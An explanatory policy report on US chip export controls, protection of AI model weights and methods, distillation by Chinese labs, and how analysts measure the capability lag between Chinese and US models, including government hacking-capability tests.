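# Export controls and the security of AI model weights as barriers to Chinese labs catching up with US developers

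## What are these barriers meant to keep from Chinese labs?

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted the sale to China of the advanced chips that companies use to build and run the most capable AI models. US developers also guard the files that hold their models, watch for customers who harvest a model's answers to train a competitor, and bind their staff to secrecy. These barriers protect a US lead at the frontier, the highest capability that any developer has reached at the time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the chip controls as an attempt to limit the compute, or computing power, that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier models, whether for civilian or military use.

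People disagree about whether these barriers keep chips, models and know-how from reaching Chinese labs. They also disagree about whether DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model rivaled leading US models in early 2025, made its progress through its own research, published work, training on the outputs of US models, or theft.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls. They most affect Nvidia, the US company that designs most of the restricted chips. Nvidia had 90 percent or more of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, according to congressional testimony by Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution. By 2025 Chinese designs had 41 percent of that market. About half of those sales were made by Huawei, the telecommunications company that now leads China's effort to make its own chips.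 The US developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, the startup Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models. Most of these companies have money at stake. Nvidia loses sales when BIS refuses a license, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the Chinese labs that they accuse of copying.

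Several US companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. Andrew Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, likewise thinks that China is pursuing a different goal. If they are right, a barrier could preserve the US lead in frontier models but do little to slow the spread of good-enough AI through the Chinese economy.

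### How developers make a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The model's weights are the numbers that record those strengths. They are useless at first, and training adjusts them to reduce the network's errors until it does what its developer wants. Anyone who has the finished weights, along with suitable chips and software, can run the model.

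The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model learns at this stage mostly by predicting the next fragment of text. Pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months and produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful.

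Post-training then shapes the base model. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Sometimes people judge the outputs, but in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer. Training on answers that a computer can check has helped produce "reasoning" models, which write out their working (a reasoning trace) before they answer. Post-training takes less compute than pretraining and more human labor. Once the model is in use, every answer also takes compute, and a long reasoning trace takes a lot of it.

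A lab therefore needs chips, data, research methods and people who know how to combine them. Assembling these and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same report's estimate.

Distillation can save some of that money. A developer sends questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and uses its answers to train a weaker "student". The practice is ordinary. Google, for example, distills its large Gemini models into the faster and cheaper Gemini Flash. Distillation can also require very little data, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. But the student needs a teacher that already exists, so distillation spreads the state of the art and does not directly advance it. It also does not give the developer the teacher's weights. Helen Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's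 Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee that distillation lets a lab speed up or skip some phases of development, but that it cannot "steal" a model wholesale.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall it. Most top US models are closed, so customers use them through an app or a programming interface (API) and never hold the weights. Many Chinese labs publish their weights; for example, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on July 16, 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for later that month, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of AI and cyber security.

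### What can leak, and what stands in the way

Five things can pass from a US developer or chipmaker to a Chinese lab, and they travel by quite different routes.

| What passes | How it travels | Barrier aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, or the use of them | Sale, smuggling, or rental over the internet from a data center abroad (remote access) | Export controls |
| Model weights | An intruder or an employee copies the files | Lab security, backed by trade-secret law |
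| Model outputs | A customer account sends prompts and saves the answers | Terms of use, account checks and monitoring |
| Research methods | Documents, internal messages, conversation, published papers | Lab security and trade-secret law for secret methods; nothing for papers |
| Skilled staff | Researchers change employers or countries | Trade-secret law, which limits what they may take along |

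Export law mainly restricts chips, but it does not ban their export entirely. BIS loosened its policy for some chips in January 2026 and now reviews license applications for certain Nvidia chips case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In November it tightened its policy on remote access with a rule that it said should keep Chinese customers from getting around the restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026).

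The US government tried export controls on model weights but has dropped them. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have barred developers from sending the weights of the most compute-intensive closed models to China. It exempted open-weight models, as the law firm Jenner & Block explains in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026, Morrison Foerster report, BIS removed the category for model weights from its control list. The weights are now protected mostly by each lab's own security. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, recommends strict control over who can access the weights, hardened computer systems and encrypted processing. It also notes that many people end up with access because so many teams work on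 a large model. RAND, a US research institute, has drawn up a five-step scale that rates such defenses by how capable an attacker they could keep out.

Commerce did once apply export law to a finished model and its use. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate out foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the legal theory novel, because BIS had held since 2009 that using software over the internet without receiving a copy is not an export. The order was prompted by fears about the models' hacking abilities, not about Chinese labs catching up, and the government soon relented, as Nextgov reported in *US to lift export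 controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Still, the episode suggests that the government could try to use export law to keep outputs from leaking, if the courts allow it.

For now, outputs have weaker protection. A lab that wants to distill a US model can open accounts like any other customer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported in early 2026 that Chinese firms had done so. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes a White House memorandum of April 23 that refers to "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The companies' terms forbid using outputs to train a competitor, so they can close the accounts for breach of contract once they find them. Toner points out that stricter checks would also catch legitimate customers, which gives companies a commercial reason to limit how strict they are.

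Skilled people are the hardest to keep from Chinese labs. Trade-secret law does not forbid a Chinese company to hire an engineer who leaves a US lab with years of experience. It does forbid the company to induce the engineer to break confidentiality, and it punishes employees who take confidential documents. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, of taking large volumes of confidential material, much of it about Google's own AI chips. It was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Toner wants clearer rules on vetting staff but warns against broad measures that would drive out the foreign researchers US labs depend on.

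Training data can also leak, including from the labs' suppliers. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US developers.

### Why copying weights differs from copying a method

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights can use the model, fine-tune it or build on it with no further research. A stolen method has to be used in training before it yields a model, but it can improve every later model the thief trains. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of rewarding a model for answers that people prefer. A rival that obtained this technique before its inventors published it could have made every language model it trained from then on much more usable.

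A lab needs chips to serve stolen weights to many users, and it needs chips, data and good engineers to turn a stolen method into a model. Chip controls therefore make a stolen method less useful to a Chinese lab. Better methods, in turn, make chip controls less effective. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that between 2012 and 2023, the compute required for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. The compute that frontier developers put into training grew about fivefold a year. Together, these rates imply that a developer with both new methods and new chips increases its effective training compute about fifteenfold a year, while one that learns every new method but adds no chips manages about threefold. This estimate is crude, since some methods help only at large scale, but it suggests that a lab relying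 on know-how alone would fall behind.

Weights and methods also need different defenses. A leading model's weights are stored in a few very large files. At one byte per number, a model the size of Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 terabytes, and Toner puts today's leading models at several terabytes. A lab can keep these files on a small number of servers and watch for large transfers. A method may be short enough to state in one sentence, and it appears in code, design documents, slides and chat messages, and is known to everyone who has used it. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and obtained details of how the company develops its technology, without needing to reach the weights. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that even the central idea of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard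 phone call.

### Published research

That idea was public. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described reinforcement learning from human feedback the same year. Lab security does not protect methods that a lab chooses to publish. Chip controls do not keep those methods secret either, though they may deny readers the machines needed to use them at full scale.

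US export law controls some technical information as well as goods, but it exempts public information. Under *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, unclassified technology or software is exempt once someone has made it available to the public without restriction, and posting it on an open website is enough. There are narrow exceptions for some encryption software and for files that can be used to produce firearms. BIS's § 734.8 also exempts fundamental research that researchers intend to publish.

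Trade-secret law also allows labs to work out a secret method by themselves. The U.S. Code (2021) counts theft, bribery and espionage as "improper means" of getting a secret, but expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* notes that an invention in public use alerts competitors that a solution exists, and may encourage them to look harder for it. For example, anyone who used a reasoning model could see that it worked through a problem before answering, though not how its developer had trained it to do so.

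Chan testified that private US developers now share less of their newest findings, while Chinese labs publish detailed technical reports and borrow from one another. Z.ai, for instance, adopted a technique that DeepSeek had devised to cut the cost of processing long texts. Chan takes the published papers and reports as evidence of real innovation. Toner also calls Chinese AI scientists and engineers innovative, and both think that distillation explains only part of China's progress. Its share is hard to measure because a lab can reach the same result through its own experiments, a published paper, a rival's outputs or a stolen document, and the finished model may look much the same in each case. Toner thinks distillation is probably not the main factor, but she adds that the public evidence does not show how much it contributes.

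## How far behind are Chinese models?

Tests of a finished Chinese model can show how it compares with US models, but they reveal little about how the lab made it. Analysts usually express the gap as a lag, which is the time between the Chinese model's release and that of the first US model to score at least as high. Published lags for 2026 range from about five weeks to more than seven months, largely because analysts use different tests and count from different dates.

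### Computing a lag

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a recent example. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes it as Moonshot's further-trained successor to Kimi K3. Moonshot opened it to customers on October 23, 2026 and published its weights on November 4. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared it with US models on the Progress Index, a scale that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for following models over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, which leaves three possible answers:

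| Count from September 1 to | What happened then | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 23 | Customers could first use K3.1 Pro | 52 days |
| November 4 | Moonshot published the weights | 64 days |
| December 3 | K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model | 93 days |

Raschka gives the last two figures, and the first follows from the same dates. The 52-day figure is closest to the usual meaning of a lag, the time a Chinese lab needed to match a US model. The 93-day figure is the age of the US capability that the best open-weight model had matched, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. By December 3 the US leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368.

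The measured lag also depends on which US model is used for comparison. Frontier scores rise in jumps, and a Chinese model usually lands between two US ones. The time since the higher-scoring US model came out is then too short an estimate of the lag, and the time since the lower-scoring one is too long. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated both for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16. On an index of general capability, K3 scored between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex of February 5 and GPT-5.4 Pro of March 5, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines fitted to all the leading models gave 6.1 months.

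These figures all measure past gaps. The time a Chinese lab will need to reach today's frontier may be longer if US progress has recently sped up. By extending the Chinese trend line, scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026.

### General capability

The index in that example comes from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

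expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as models improve. Epoch fits all these numbers together, so it can compare models that were not tested on all the same benchmarks, including models from different years.

Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has come from the United States. Among models released up to about the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. For the months after January 2026, it found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Open-weight and Chinese models are different categories, but the best open-weight models of early 2026 were Chinese. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, slightly above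 the 150.2 of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, released the same day in April.

The four-month figure may be somewhat low. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. Kimi K2.6 is an example of a possible reason for the difference. The first US model to beat its score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 153.5 in November 2025, five months before K2.6. But OpenAI's GPT-5 had come within two points of K2.6's score in August. A smooth curve between those two US models would cross K2.6's score well before November and give a longer lag.

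These scores are noisy. The confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, wide enough to contain the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Other models' intervals are similar, so part of the error is probably shared and matters less when comparing models. Epoch also revises its scores as results come in. Between two versions of its table, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 144.6 to 146.5 while GPT-5 stayed at 150.0, which reduced DeepSeek's deficit by the equivalent of a month and a half of frontier progress.

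### Hacking

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested Chinese models on hacking. Both care about the lag because it is the time defenders have before a dangerous ability becomes available in an open-weight model.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported on two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, graded from novice to expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran the models on a "cyber range", a simulated company network that the model has to break into step by step. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven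 months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model even when it was new.

AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the short tasks more than the ranges because it has many more short tasks. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

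Kimi K3 came out that same month, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it jointly. In one test, ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent and the leading US models averaged 76.2 percent. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target, while the best US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On a 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 did finish the whole attack once in ten attempts, and it beat GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

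The two institutes measured these gaps in test scores and did not convert them into months. They ran only a selection of tests and called the results preliminary. They also switched off the safeguards that normally stop the US models from helping hackers. That is the right choice for comparing ability, but the public versions of those models would have refused some of the tasks.

K3.1 Pro did much better on a new set of ranges. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it roughly matched Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier of June 2026. Measured to K3.1 Pro's launch in October, the lag was four to five months, and AISI concluded that the gap "has broadly held" since July. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate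 network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Neither broke into the most difficult network, though two newer OpenAI models already had.

With ten attempts each, three successes against two could easily be chance, so the test supports only rough equality. Maier notes that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights, so AISI's result may understate what Moonshot can build.

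### The 2.7 percent gap

The most widely repeated figure comes from Stanford University's annual AI Index. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the best US model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 on Arena, a public leaderboard, and a model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, scored 1,464.

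Arena shows people two models' answers to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. It turns the votes into ratings similar to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a lead of 39 points gives the US model a chance of winning of

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

People would prefer Opus 4.6 about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent figure is the 39-point gap divided by the lower rating, 1,464, which depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the models would have ratings of 503 and 464, and the same votes would produce a gap of 8.4 percent.

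The Next Web reports that the gap has shrunk since May 2023, when it was between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points. Those earlier figures are differences in scores on ordinary benchmarks, while the later figure is a ratio of Arena ratings, so comparing them doesn't show how much the gap has narrowed.

A 56 percent win rate is evidence that people found the two models' answers about equally good, but it does not prove that the models are equally able, because many of the prompts may be too easy to show a difference. By July a Chinese model, Kimi K3, led one of these rankings. The Decoder reported that it had 1,679 points for building web pages against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5, which implies that voters preferred K3 about 57 percent of the time. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 scored about 39 percent and some US models scored close to 90.

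### Why the measures disagree

As the split between web pages and mathematics shows, the measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and developers choose which results to advertise. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. None tested hacking, and few tested serious mathematics.

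Easy tests also hide differences. When CAISI compared an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with GPT-5, the Chinese model was half a point behind on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test on which both scored almost 90 percent. It was 7 points behind on fixing software bugs and more than 33 points behind on one of the hacking tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) similarly warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks to measure the gap over several years, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era.

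Public benchmark scores may also mislead, because a lab can train its model on tasks that resemble a well-known test and raise the score by more than the model's general ability. Private tests, whose questions or answers the labs never see, make this harder. The difference seemed to show when Artificial Analysis changed another of its scales, the Intelligence Index. On October 23, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the old version, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version in which private or held-out tests made up 60 percent of the weight. Opus 5.5 still scored 58, but K3.1 Pro fell to 46, widening the gap from 3 points to 12.

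The details only partly support the conclusion that K3.1 Pro had been tuned to public tests. The gap was widest on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks. Neither appears to be among the private tests, because the others that Artificial Analysis describes as private or held out already add up to 60 percent. By the published weights, those two tests account for about 7 of the 12 points, so most of the change seems to come from harder and more scientific tasks.

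Coding tests give better evidence of tuning. K3.1 Pro came first among all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which does not appear to be private. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a software project would accept the model's changes, no open-weight model scored above 28 percent, compared with 46 percent for Opus 5.5. But the two tests demand somewhat different skills, and Chinese models can also do well on private tests. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked K3 second to Fable 5 on a fully private test of office work.

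Finally, the usual method counts from the day a US lab released a model, which may be long after the lab had it. Mythos Preview is the clearest case. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous that it set up a program costing more than $100 million to secure important software. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of the model from February 24, 2026, and selected organizations from April 7. The public got a model of roughly similar capability, Fable 5, on June 9. Counting from June instead of February would make a Chinese model that reaches this level look three and a half months closer. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, so it is unclear how much this method distorts the gap. scaling01 thinks that counting unreleased models would widen the US lead, because US labs test their models for safety more thoroughly before release.

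### The size of the lag and its direction

The Progress Index gives the clearest sign that the gap is narrowing, because it puts old and new models on one scale. Raschka found that DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when DeepSeek published its weights in January 2025. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Three models are limited evidence, but Epoch's averages and AISI's hacking tests also point to a shorter lag in the first half of 2026 than in 2025.

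The lag may not have kept shrinking since the summer. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking has stayed at four to seven months. On the new Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

Some observers think China has already caught up. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made that claim in a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", published after K3's release. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he argued that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag. K3's results on everyday tasks partly support this view. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third in the world, 3 points behind the leader, and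 scaling01 used that index to estimate a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. The same calculation on Epoch's broader index gave the four to five months mentioned above.

In late 2026, the best Chinese models were probably two to three months behind released US models on everyday coding and office work, and four to six months behind across a wider range of tasks. They may be further behind in advanced mathematics and science, where the score gaps are large but hard to convert into months. Projections differ on whether Chinese models will catch up. When scaling01 extended the July trend lines, they showed that Chinese models would overtake US ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never catch up on Epoch's.

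## Which chips does US law keep from China?

US law requires a license to sell China a chip whose performance exceeds certain limits, and BIS decides how strictly to review applications. As of December 2026, BIS normally refuses licenses for chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation (a "presumption of denial") and considers the older H200 and weaker chips case by case. A chip below all the limits needs no license unless BIS has written to the seller to require one, as it did for Nvidia's H20 in 2025.

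The limits also apply to chips made abroad. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes Nvidia's processors using US technology and equipment, so the foreign direct product rule brings them under US export law.

### How the law measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest figure counts.

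Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which applies only if the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. The legal definition does not count this shortcut.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's die in square millimeters. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,832 / 814, or about 19.4. BIS added this measure in 2023 because buyers could easily avoid a limit on TPP alone by using smaller chips. A quarter-size H100 would have a TPP of only 3,958, and a buyer could connect four of them to recover most of the original's computing power, but each chip's density would still be about 19.4.

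### October 2022: the limit on links between chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), which represents US chipmakers, described them as limits on China's development and production of certain chips and chipmaking equipment, but they also restricted what China could buy. Exporting an AI chip to China required a license if the chip had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second.

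The condition on links reflected how developers train large models. They divide the work among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. If the links are slow, the chips spend more time waiting for each other's results.

The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by bringing a chip under one of the limits. Its A100, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, only just met both conditions. Nvidia instead sold China the A800, which had the same processing performance but links of 400 gigabytes a second. It then cut the H100's links from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second to make the H800. The H800 had a TPP more than three times the limit but was still legal to sell to China without a license.

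### October 2023: the H20

A year later BIS closed this gap. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on links and set new limits on TPP and density for chips designed or marketed for data centers:

| Tier | A chip is in this tier if it has |
|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

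License applications for chips in the upper tier faced a presumption of denial. Sellers could ship some lower-tier chips to China after notifying BIS and giving it time to object. The A800 and H800 fell in the upper tier. So did the RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card, because chips outside the data center market also needed a license if they had a TPP of 4,800 or more.

Nvidia's answer was the H20. It uses the same size of die as the H100 but performs only about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

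296 × 8 = 2,368

2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's TPP is 32 points below 2,400, where the first test for the lower tier begins. The second test begins at a TPP of 1,600, which the H20 exceeds, but it also requires a density of at least 3.2, which the H20 doesn't reach. The H20 therefore met neither test and needed no license. Nvidia also designed two smaller chips for China to stay just under the limits of the second test. The L20 had a density of about 3.1, below the 3.2 limit, and the L2 had a TPP of 1,544, below the 1,600 limit.

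| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (gigabytes per second) | Position when Nvidia introduced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Under the 2022 limit on links |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | Under the 2022 limit on links |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Under the 2023 limits on TPP and density |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Over the 2023 limits |

The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance, but it could compete with chips that the law kept from China at generating text with a language model. The model has to read its weights from memory again for each new fragment of text, and the processor often waits for them. Speed therefore often depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its memory, which neither measure includes. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second, against the H100's 3,350. BIS also no longer limited the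 links between chips, so Nvidia could restore them to full speed.

The 2023 rules also covered Chinese companies' offices and data centers abroad. Since November 17, 2023, sellers have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the chips are going. Some sellers evidently doubted this, because BIS reminded them of the requirement on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

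### Memory and chipmaking tools

Limits on finished chips are less useful if Chinese manufacturers can make equivalents. BIS therefore began restricting sales of chipmaking tools in 2022 and revised those restrictions in October 2023 with a companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (BIS, 2023).

In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips mounted next to the processor. HBM lets chips like the H20 read data from memory quickly. Chinese companies that design their own AI processors need it too, and three companies outside China (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) made nearly all of it. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied to memory stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter, a limit low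 enough to cover all HBM then in production. According to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the rule also brought additional foreign-made products under US law. BIS needed that wider reach because two of the three memory makers are South Korean.

The memory limit applied to HBM sold separately. When the HBM was already part of a processor, the processor's TPP and density determined whether the seller needed a license. A Chinese company could therefore buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM built in, but not the same memory for its own chips.

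### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The H20 was still below the published limits, which had not changed, but BIS can require a license by notifying a company directly, without issuing a rule. Nvidia said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold chips and purchase commitments.

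The ban lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

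### Licenses for the H200

In December 2025, after an October summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers and pay 25 percent of the proceeds to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is nearly seven times that of the H20.

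BIS put the decision into law on January 15, 2026. Its rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X chip, which BIS also names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above it. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000 and remains under the presumption of denial.

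An applicant also has to meet a series of conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exports will not delay US orders or take up manufacturing capacity that US customers need.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau do not exceed half of the number shipped to US customers.
- An independent US laboratory checks samples from each shipment to confirm the chip's performance.
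- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers to keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely, and the applicant lists remote users in China and several other countries.

The case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States on their way to China, and the US government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when they enter. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects the money on import.

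These licenses produced few sales at first. By July 2026 the US had approved more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat. Each company's US license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

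Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips and related products to China in the three months to October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carried a Reuters report.

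Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers by then, so US law was no longer the main obstacle for them. The Chinese government had restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on US technology. Reuters reported that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a licensed chip stored there has already cleared US export controls. But the 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the chips in Hong Kong made up the whole $2.4 billion in those accounts, they would have cost $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200.

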